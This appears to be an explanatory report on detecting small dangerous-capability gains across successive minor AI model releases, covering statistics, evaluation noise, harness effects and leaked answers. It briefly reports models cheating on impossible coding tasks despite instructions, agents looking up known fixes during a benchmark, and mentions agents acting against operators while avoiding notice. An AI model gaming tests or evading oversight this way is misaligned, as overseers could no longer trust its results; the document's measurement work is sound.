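# Detecting meaningful capability changes between minor AI model releases

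## The problem of small steps and the terms needed to discuss it

Companies that build large AI models revise them every few weeks or months. They test new versions for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of these versions are minor releases, which are updates of an existing model that the developer presents as incremental improvements. One minor release may raise a model's ability by so little that a test cannot distinguish the gain from chance, but the gains from several in a row can add up to a dangerous level of ability. The task is to detect this gradual increase early enough to act on it, using tests that are practical for the developer to run on every release.

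### How often new versions appear

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and its *Release notes* describe the model as "an incremental update to Opus 4". Opus 4.5 followed on 24 November 2025, then 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The gaps between these seven versions average 69 days, and the shortest, from 4.7 to 4.8, is 42. The company also has other model lines, and its *Claude Platform release notes* record two smaller 5.5 models within about two weeks of Opus 5.5 and a new version of the larger Fable model on 9 November.

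OpenAI has moved faster. 9to5Mac dates GPT-5 to 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 to that November. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes it as the latest family in the GPT-5 series, with largely the same safety approach as before. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 5 March. Its *Changelog* for outside programmers adds GPT-5.5 on 24 April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, is dated 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. That makes nine steps in 467 days, or about one every 52 days. They do not form a single line of descent, because they mix flagship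 models with a coding variant and a model from Terra, OpenAI's name for a cheaper tier.

Version numbers are only a rough guide to the size of a step, and some changes have no number. Programmers who request "chat-latest" from OpenAI get whichever version that name currently refers to, and OpenAI replaced that version on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering. It also cut one setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February. An outside tester who ran the same test in January and again in February could have measured two different systems under the same name.

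### Thresholds, and two sizes of evaluation

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three risk areas. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give novices meaningful help in making known weapons, beyond what 2021 tools could offer. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic has similar thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1.

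These thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help. No single automated test measures this, so a full evaluation gathers the evidence needed to judge it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The report contrasts automated tests, which are fairly quick but give only partial insight, with expert red teaming and human uplift studies. In red teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous help. In an uplift study, researchers give novices a task with and without the model and compare how often they succeed. Both methods need skilled people and more time.

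Testing a minor release can take nearly as long as the gap between releases. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the team received access on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. One outside team therefore took 18 days to cover one risk area, and only 22 days separate GPT-6.1 Terra from GPT-6.2. The testing was worthwhile. With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests from the team's screening-evasion test, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. But a developer that repeated every part of such work, including uplift studies, for every release would be testing almost constantly.

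Developers therefore work in two stages. A screening evaluation is an automated test that takes few resources and runs on every release, and its result determines whether a full evaluation should follow. OpenAI calls its automated tests "Scalable Evaluations" and the more resource-intensive studies "Deep Dives", and gives the faster pace of releases as a reason for the division. For each automated test, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier of capability, because the results would probably not change its assessment. This is sensible, but it means that the evidence that the new model has not moved far must come from the automated tests and comparisons with earlier models. The earlier model in such a comparison is the reference model.

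Many of the cheap tests are agent evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. These tests need a harness, the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, limits and scoring rules, so a score reflects the model and harness together. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, better tools or extra training. OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find methods that its own staff did not.

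### How a score can be wrong

A model that passes 75 of 250 tasks scores 30%, but a different 250 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value that unlimited measurement would give. For pass-or-fail tasks that are independent of one another, it comes from a short formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

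Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. With 250 tasks, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points when p is 30% and 3.2 when p is 50%. About two in three measured scores fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% fall within two. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

Published standard errors for agent tests are of this size. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, gives a standard error on Terminal-Bench 4.0 of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5 and between 1.6 and 2 points for the other Claude models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the standard error is between 3.5 and 5 points. The page also reports that Opus 5 scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Anthropic's own test and 51.8% on the public leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored 29.0% in Anthropic's test and 30.0% on the leaderboard. Anthropic describes both differences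 as within noise, and the standard errors support that.

Any rule for reading such scores can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by signaling a change when nothing has changed, or it can miss a real change. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a stated size, so a test with 80% power misses one such change in five. A stricter rule produces fewer false alarms but more missed changes, and reducing both at once requires more or better data. For a developer, a missed change can be much worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary full evaluation, while a missed change may lead to a dangerous model being released to the public without the safeguards it needed.

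### A worked example

An invented case, with round numbers, shows how these pieces combine:

- An evaluation has about 250 pass-or-fail tasks.
- The developer has set a threshold at a score of 50%.
- The reference model, which had a full evaluation, has a true success rate of 30%.
- Each later release truly gains 2 points.
- Every measured score has a standard error of 3 points.

Suppose the developer makes an unpaired comparison, treating the scores of each release and the one before it as separate measurements. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The z value is the difference divided by its standard error, so a true gain of 2 points gives an expected z of 2/4.2, or about 0.5. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which limits false alarms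 to 5%. The measured score would have to rise by more than 8 points to be significant.

The power of this comparison is about 8%, hardly better than the 5% of alarms that two identical models would set off. About one in ten of even those few detections would point the wrong way, to a fall in ability. And nothing improves as the releases go by:

| Release | True score | Expected z against the previous release | Points left to the threshold |
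|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | – | 20 |
| First | 32% | 0.5 | 18 |
| Fifth | 40% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ninth | 48% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Tenth | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

The tenth release reaches the threshold by a step that looks exactly like the first. Ten releases take just under two years at the pace of the Opus series and about 17 months at OpenAI's. The expected difference between the tenth release and the reference model is 20 points, with a z of 4.7, which no analyst would attribute to chance. The developer missed this change because it compared only adjacent releases.

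The developer should also watch for a score of 50%, but that check is not enough on its own. It is unreliable near 50%, since a model whose true rate is exactly 50% will score below 50% about half the time. Even when the check works, the developer gets the warning only when the finished model is waiting for release, with weeks of expert testing still to do.

Real gains are less regular than this, and some are larger. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. In the invented evaluation, a gain of that size would have an expected z of only 1.2. So a gain large enough to feature in a launch announcement could still be mistaken for noise in a 250-task screening test.

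### Two ways for a change to escape notice

The worked example covers one test across many releases, but a change can also go unnoticed within a single release when it consists of small shifts spread over many evaluations. Anthropic reports five evaluations of cyber capability alone for Opus 5, in addition to outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has separate groups of evaluations for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

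Suppose a release truly gains 2 points on each of twenty evaluations like the invented one. Chance would still push some of the scores down. On average, about fourteen would rise and six would fall, and hardly any of the differences would be significant by itself. An assessor might reasonably call those results mixed. SecureBio found "mixed changes relative to earlier models" in GPT-6.2 Astra, and no distinct step change in biological capability. The changes may really have been mixed, but the separate results would look much the same if the model had improved slightly at everything.

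An analyst has to carry evidence forward from one release to the next to detect small steps over time, and pool results within a release to detect small shifts across many tests. But a pooled average can hide a sharp gain on the one test that matters. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can perform alike on general assessments even when one of them has improved in a narrow area relevant to a risk. A developer can face both small steps and small shifts at once, when successive releases each bring small gains on many tests.

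### What makes a change meaningful

A test of statistical significance shows only whether a difference this large would be surprising if nothing had changed. The result depends heavily on the number of tasks. With 25,000 tasks instead of 250, every standard error in the worked example would shrink tenfold, and a 2-point gain anywhere on the scale would have a z of nearly 5. A rise from 5% to 7% would then be clearly significant, even though the model would still be 43 points short of the threshold. With 250 tasks, a rise from 48% to 50% reaches the threshold but is not significant.

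A change is meaningful for safety when it takes the model across a threshold, or so close to one that the next few releases could cross it before anyone finishes a full evaluation. This depends on the size of the gain, the remaining distance to the threshold and the pace of releases. In the worked example, a gain of 2 points covers a tenth of the remaining distance when the starting point is the reference model, and all of it at the tenth release.

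How much a small improvement matters also depends on which threshold comes next. Anthropic observes that the exact moment a model crosses a threshold matters less once the safeguards for it are in place. By that reasoning, a better score on tests of known biological weapons changes little for Opus 5, which already has the protections for CB-1, while the same improvement on tests of new weapons could change a great deal. Similarly, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and judges that none is High in AI self-improvement. The changes to look for in their successors are therefore movements towards Critical in the first two areas and towards High in the third.

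A model's distance from a threshold is an estimate. The 50% threshold is a score on a test that stands in for a real ability, and a model's score depends on how hard the testers worked to elicit that ability. A model that scores 46% after a week of elicitation may be closer to a dangerous level of the ability than one that scores 48% after three months.

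## How much an agent's score varies when nothing has changed

A developer who runs an agent evaluation twice on the same model, with the same harness and settings, will usually get two different scores. If a new release outscores the previous one by no more than the usual gap between two such runs, the gain is weak evidence that anything has changed.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Raising the temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

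In practice, a model often does not give the same answer to the same request. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, so the same request can get different answers at quiet and busy times.

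*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such rounding can move a score. The study ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one reasoning model using a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average) was 9.2 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.0 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, these figures fell to zero and 0.1. The hardware and batch size changed between runs, but someone testing a hosted model can't control them and would see the effect as noise.

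Running a model as an agent adds randomness. A search tool may return different pages on different days, and a command may finish just inside its time limit in one run and just outside it in the next. If a language model grades the work, its grading varies too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test for agents that work with images, reports standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models across three complete reruns. Grading one fixed set of transcripts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.8 points. These figures suggest that the grader contributes much of the noise, though three repeats are too few to measure a spread well.

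Small differences then grow, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared the transcripts of coding agents token by token. For one agent, the typical pair of runs split at the fifth token at the model's usual temperature, and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair at temperature 0, the task was to change Django, a web programming library, and the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the model went straight to a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, though they did not test this.

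### Luck in the choice of tasks and luck within a task

The formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), combines two kinds of chance, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates. Suppose each task has its own success rate x, the share of attempts that the model would pass if it tried for ever. For a single run of n tasks, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is then:

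variance = (variance of x across tasks + average of x(1 − x)) / n

If x is the agent's chance of passing a given task, the variance of x reflects the choice of tasks, since a sample with more easy tasks gives a higher score. The average of x(1 − x) reflects randomness within each task. Running every task K times divides the variance from this randomness by K but doesn't change the variance from the choice of tasks.

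Miller works through a case in which success rates range evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. Two runs per task bring the total down to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, a reduction of a third. Four runs bring it to 1/8, a reduction of half. Even unlimited runs leave the 1/12 from the choice of tasks, so two thirds is the most that repetition can remove. In an evaluation of 250 tasks, the size used in the worked example above, this gives:

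| Runs per task | Reduction in variance | Standard error, including choice of tasks | Run-to-run spread on the same 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 2 | one third | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | one half | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | three fifths | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Unlimited | two thirds | 1.8 points | 0 |

A developer who keeps rerunning the same tasks sees only the last column. After ten runs, the average still has a standard error of 2 points as a measure of the model's ability on tasks of this kind, even though it looks accurate to within a point or so.

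Repeating runs helps most when the agent passes many tasks only some of the time. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats could therefore cut the standard error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 42% in Miller's example. But each attempt was a single answer written at a low temperature, and agents may well be less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 test points, and 16 of them gave mixed results. Its designers chose a mid-range model because its results were inconsistent enough to show the variance, so half is probably towards the high end. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's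 example, two thirds of tasks would give mixed results in five attempts.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

The largest measurement for agents comes from Bjarnason and colleagues. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects, with automated tests to check each repair. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two harnesses, and in each harness at both the model's recommended temperature and 0. Ten runs of each of these 12 configurations produced 60,000 attempts.

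The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A developer who compared single runs would therefore often see a 2-point gain, like the one in the worked example, when the agent had not improved.

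Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread, which rose in four of the six pairings and stayed the same in the other two. It also changed what the researchers were measuring. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had already given a theoretical argument against this shortcut. If success rates on true-or-false questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a truly deterministic temperature 0 would turn every rate above one half into certain success and every rate below it into certain failure. This would remove the randomness in answering each question but triple the variance from the choice of questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run would be no smaller, and repeating the run would no longer reduce it.

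The published figures also show roughly how much of the variance in an agent's score comes from within-task randomness. With R2E-Gym, the more elaborate harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% at its recommended temperature. For 500 tasks, the formula gives that score a standard error of 2.1 points, while the run-to-run standard deviation was 1.5 points. Comparing the squares of these two numbers shows that within-task randomness made up about half of the variance. The same calculation for all 12 configurations gives shares from under a fifth to more than nine tenths, with a median of about half. Each share is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten runs, but the median falls between the quarter that Zhou and colleagues found for single answers and the two thirds in Miller's example.

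Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the true change, then each agent needs

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

runs of the whole test. The 1.96 is the usual limit for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%. Rounding up gives these numbers of runs per agent:

| True change | Smallest spread (0.7) | Median spread (1.5) | Largest spread (1.8) |
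|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |

At the median spread and 80% power, detecting a 2-point change takes 9,000 attempts across the two agents, and detecting a 1-point change takes 36,000. A safety test may require higher power. At 95% power, detecting a 2-point change takes 15 runs of each agent.

All of these numbers apply to a fixed set of tasks. The σ in the formula is the spread between runs on the same 500 problems, so it doesn't include the variation that comes from which problems are in the set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example. Of 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Every rerun will show the same 2-point difference, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. Nine runs per agent can likewise show that a release does better on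 these 500 problems without showing that it is better at repairing software in general. Only more tasks can reduce that uncertainty. For a dangerous capability, the general ability matters because an attacker's targets will not come from the developer's test set.

Repeats are more useful for telling whether two similar models differ. Mostly the same tasks are hard for both models, so comparing them task by task, which a later section explains, cancels much of the luck in the choice of tasks. Wang found that, across many pairs of models, run-to-run noise usually made up most of the remaining variation.

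### Wider spreads on other tests

SWE-bench Verified averages over 500 tasks, which makes its score less noisy, but many agent evaluations are much smaller. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran an unchanged agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times on 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a mean of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 4.0. The median standard deviation within a single game was 18.8 points, so averaging over the 20 games had already removed most of the noise.

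With a standard deviation of 4.0, the formula above gives 63 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point change. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs could easily be a third too high or almost half too low, and the number of runs needed grows with its square, so the real requirement might be anywhere from about 30 to about 210. The researchers picked this agent after seeing its results, and they could not rule out unannounced changes at the provider between the first run in August and the other nine in September.

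In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested coding agents on one task, improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. Each run's score was the probability that the resulting program ranked a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a hidden set of a million flights. Three agents each made 52 runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash and 52 on the larger GLM-5.3. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher. That many runs were enough to establish the gain beyond reasonable doubt, but it was smaller than the standard deviation between identical runs, 0.0104. A comparison of one run each would have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

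They estimate that detecting this upgrade takes about 21 runs of each model. Their formula is the same as the one above, apart from rounding, and in both the answer depends only on the size of the change relative to the run-to-run spread. The upgrade changed the score by 0.87 standard deviations, whereas a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 1.3 standard deviations and needs only 9 runs. The differences between agents running on the same model were smaller still, and would have taken from 39 to 113 runs to detect. Their counts come from a single task with a continuous score, so they do not carry over to a pass rate. Still, this upgrade was a move to a larger model, which is usually a bigger step than a minor release, so a minor release may take more runs to detect.

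Adding tasks does not always solve the problem of variation between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which agents use software tools and a language model grades the results. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If luck on each task were independent of luck on the others, the standard deviation could be at most 4.7 points, and only if every task had the same chance of success. Something therefore probably affected many tasks in the same direction within a run, as a slow or broken tool server would. Adding tasks to the same run does not average out such an effect, but spreading runs over different days can.

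These spreads range from 0.7 to 5.4 points, a factor of more than seven. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes that a team has to measure its own spread rather than use an estimate from another model or set of tasks. She cites a recommendation from reinforcement learning of at least 20 trial runs. A developer could accumulate these runs gradually by rerunning the reference model a few times whenever it tests a new release, which would also reveal any drift in the test.

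### Reliability and reach

Averaging repeated runs gives a better estimate of one quantity, pass@1, the probability that the model solves a task in a single attempt. The same runs can supply two others. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model passed a task c times in m runs, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

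pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent passes a task in 6 of 10 runs, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 can be large. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The agent solved more than half of the problems at least once in five attempts, but fewer than one in six all five times. Devstral-2 in the simpler harness was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

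A release can change one of these measures and barely affect another. On a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, the reference model always solves 20, solves another 40 half of the time, and never solves the last 40. One new release raises the success rate on the middle group from 50% to 80%. A different release has the same success rate as the reference model on that group, but solves 10 of the tasks the reference model never solves, each 10% of the time.

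| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40.0% | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| More reliable release | 52.0% | 60.0% | 33.1% |
| Release with wider reach | 41.0% | 66.5% | 21.3% |

The more reliable release gains 12 points on the usual measure, although the reference model could do all the same things with a few retries. The release with wider reach can do ten new things but gains only one point, which none of the tests described above would be able to distinguish from run-to-run noise.

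Which of these changes matters more depends on the threat. Jarmak advises choosing the measure whose definition of failure is closest to what counts as failure in real use, and the same reasoning applies to misuse. Someone trying to break into a computer system can let a model try many times and can easily recognise a success. Pass@k suits that threat, with k set to the number of attempts an attacker could make. Retrying can greatly help anyone who can check the results. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay task, keeping the best of three attempts, chosen by a score that the agents could see, improved the typical result by 0.0081, nearly as much as moving to the larger model did.

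A novice following a model's instructions in a laboratory, by contrast, cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one, and each mistake may set the work back by weeks. The danger therefore rises with the model's reliability, which pass^k tracks. Small gains in reliability also compound over many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, all ten will succeed 35% of the time, and at 95% per step this rises to 60%. For an expert, who can spot and discard bad answers, pass@k is again the better guide. OpenAI's thresholds in biology and chemistry cover help to both groups, so a developer may need both measures within one risk area. Pass^k also suits evaluations of an agent that acts against its operator's wishes and has to avoid notice, since one slip among many actions could expose it.

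Pass@k takes many runs to estimate where it matters most. Ten runs cannot give a direct estimate for any k above 10. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts on average, ten runs will show no success 90% of the time, yet an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one. For threats where an attacker can try many times, extra runs are most useful on tasks that the reference model has never solved.

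## When the test changes instead of the model

Repeated runs average out luck, but not a change in the test itself, such as a faster computer or a more lenient grader, because it pushes every score the same way. Suppose the developer in the worked example has adopted a more generous test setup since measuring the reference model, and the new setup adds 6 points to any model's score. A release with a true gain of 2 points will appear to have gained 8, and one with no true gain will appear to have gained 6. More data would only make that false gain look more certain. With 25,000 tasks instead of 250, it would have a z of about 14.

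### A rise from 5% to 18% that never happened

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the safety report on Claude Opus 4.1, includes results from a test that gives models impossible coding tasks and tells them not to cheat. An AI classifier counts how often they cheat anyway, for example by writing code that fits only the test's own examples. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time and Opus 4 cheated 19% of the time, so the two models behave almost identically on this test. But the original report on Opus 4 mistakenly gave its rate as 5%. Comparing Opus 4.1 with that figure would have suggested that a minor release had more than tripled the rate of cheating.

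The error had also reversed an older comparison. The original report showed Opus 4 cheating half as often as the smaller Sonnet 4 (5% against 10%), but the corrected figures show it cheating nearly three times as often (19% against 7%). The addendum also corrects scores on two of the five criteria in a biosecurity test. Anthropic did not fix the cheating figures in the original report until 2 September, four weeks after the addendum, so anyone who took a reference score from that report in August would still have seen the false rise. Evaluators could have found the error by rerunning Opus 4, but not by running Opus 4.1 more times.

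### Memory limits, time limits and faulty servers

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they complete by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's scores on version 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same harness and tasks throughout. Under the strictest limit, the system shut down an agent's virtual computer as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory. With no limit, the model scored 6 points higher.

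Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than noise would explain, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The test became easier because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. The change did not help all models equally. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit. Others write the mathematics from scratch and avoid the problem.

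On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, increasing the memory fivefold added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Even that is most of the 2-point gain in the worked example. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the settings are documented and match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they have not measured the effect.

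Time and token limits can have similar effects. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task a limit of eight hours so that the strongest models would rarely run out of time. Sonnet 5 still hit limits on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A new release that reasons at greater length than its predecessor could therefore lose points by hitting a limit that the older model never reached.

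The servers that run the model can also go wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfiguration corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Evaluations that miss a decline that users notice might also miss a real gain of similar size.

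These faults also show a limit of testing two models at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the routing error lasted from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. Someone who compared Opus 4.1 with Sonnet 4 on 30 August would have overestimated the difference between them, because only Sonnet 4 had known faults that day.

### A different harness or grader

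Changing the harness can move a score further than changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Some measured harness effects are partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one harness setting moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but rerunning a different model with nothing changed moved its score by 13.

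Averaged over many benchmarks, the choice of model affects scores more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates a 45-point gap between the best and worst models and a 9-point gap between the best and worst harnesses. Harness differences are therefore less of a concern when comparing a strong model with a weak one. But two consecutive minor releases may differ by only 2 points, and a harness effect much smaller than 9 points would be enough to hide that difference.

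Using the same harness for both models removes its effect from the comparison only if it helps both equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Its estimates range from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, though many had only two or three harnesses to compare. It also calculates that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. A developer has to test in more than one harness to reduce this kind of uncertainty.

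Adding even one line to a prompt can change a model's evaluation results. On 16 April 2026, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding product, Claude Code, to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one on which both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 dropped by 3%. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 in Claude Code before that day with Opus 4.7 after it would have measured the effects of both the new instruction and the new model.

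A new grader can shift scores even when it usually agrees with the old one. Jarmak gives an example of two graders that agree on 90 of 100 answers. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and each passes 5 that the other fails, so both give a score of 90%. If one grader instead passed all ten disputed answers, they would still agree on 90 of 100, but their scores would be 95% and 85%. Kappa, a common measure that corrects agreement for chance, would barely differ between the two cases (0.44 and 0.46). Before replacing a grader, a developer should run both the old and new graders on the same transcripts and compare their scores, as well as how often they agree.

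### Leaked answers

A model may have seen a test's tasks or solutions during training. A new release often has more recent training data than the reference model, so its score on a public test can rise without any gain in ability. Rerunning the reference model does not remove this advantage. Jarmak recommends measuring the gap between scores on public and private tasks, and using tasks newer than the model. If a release gains 8 points on public tasks and 1 on comparable private ones, exposure to the public tasks during training is a likely explanation.

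Agents can also look up answers during the test. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, and found that Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the projects' change history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These restrictions widened the gap between the models from 12 to 19 points. The fixes Opus looked up had accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but it lost only 14 points under the restrictions, so it could apparently solve most of those problems unaided.

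How a developer corrects for leaks affects a model's score. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found leaked or unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts. In one setup, it marked three such answers wrong without rerunning them. In another, it blocked the leaks and reran eleven problems, and the model still solved eight. Marking a leaked answer wrong can therefore understate a model's ability, which in a safety test is more dangerous than overstating it.

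### Scores near the ceiling

A test becomes less able to detect progress as scores approach the maximum. A standard statistical model assumes that an improvement multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Under that assumption, an improvement that raises one AI model from 50% to 60% would raise another from 95% to only 96.6%. In an unpaired comparison on 250 tasks, the expected z-score is 2.3 for the first gain and 0.9 for the second. Progress therefore seems to slow down even when models are improving as fast as before.

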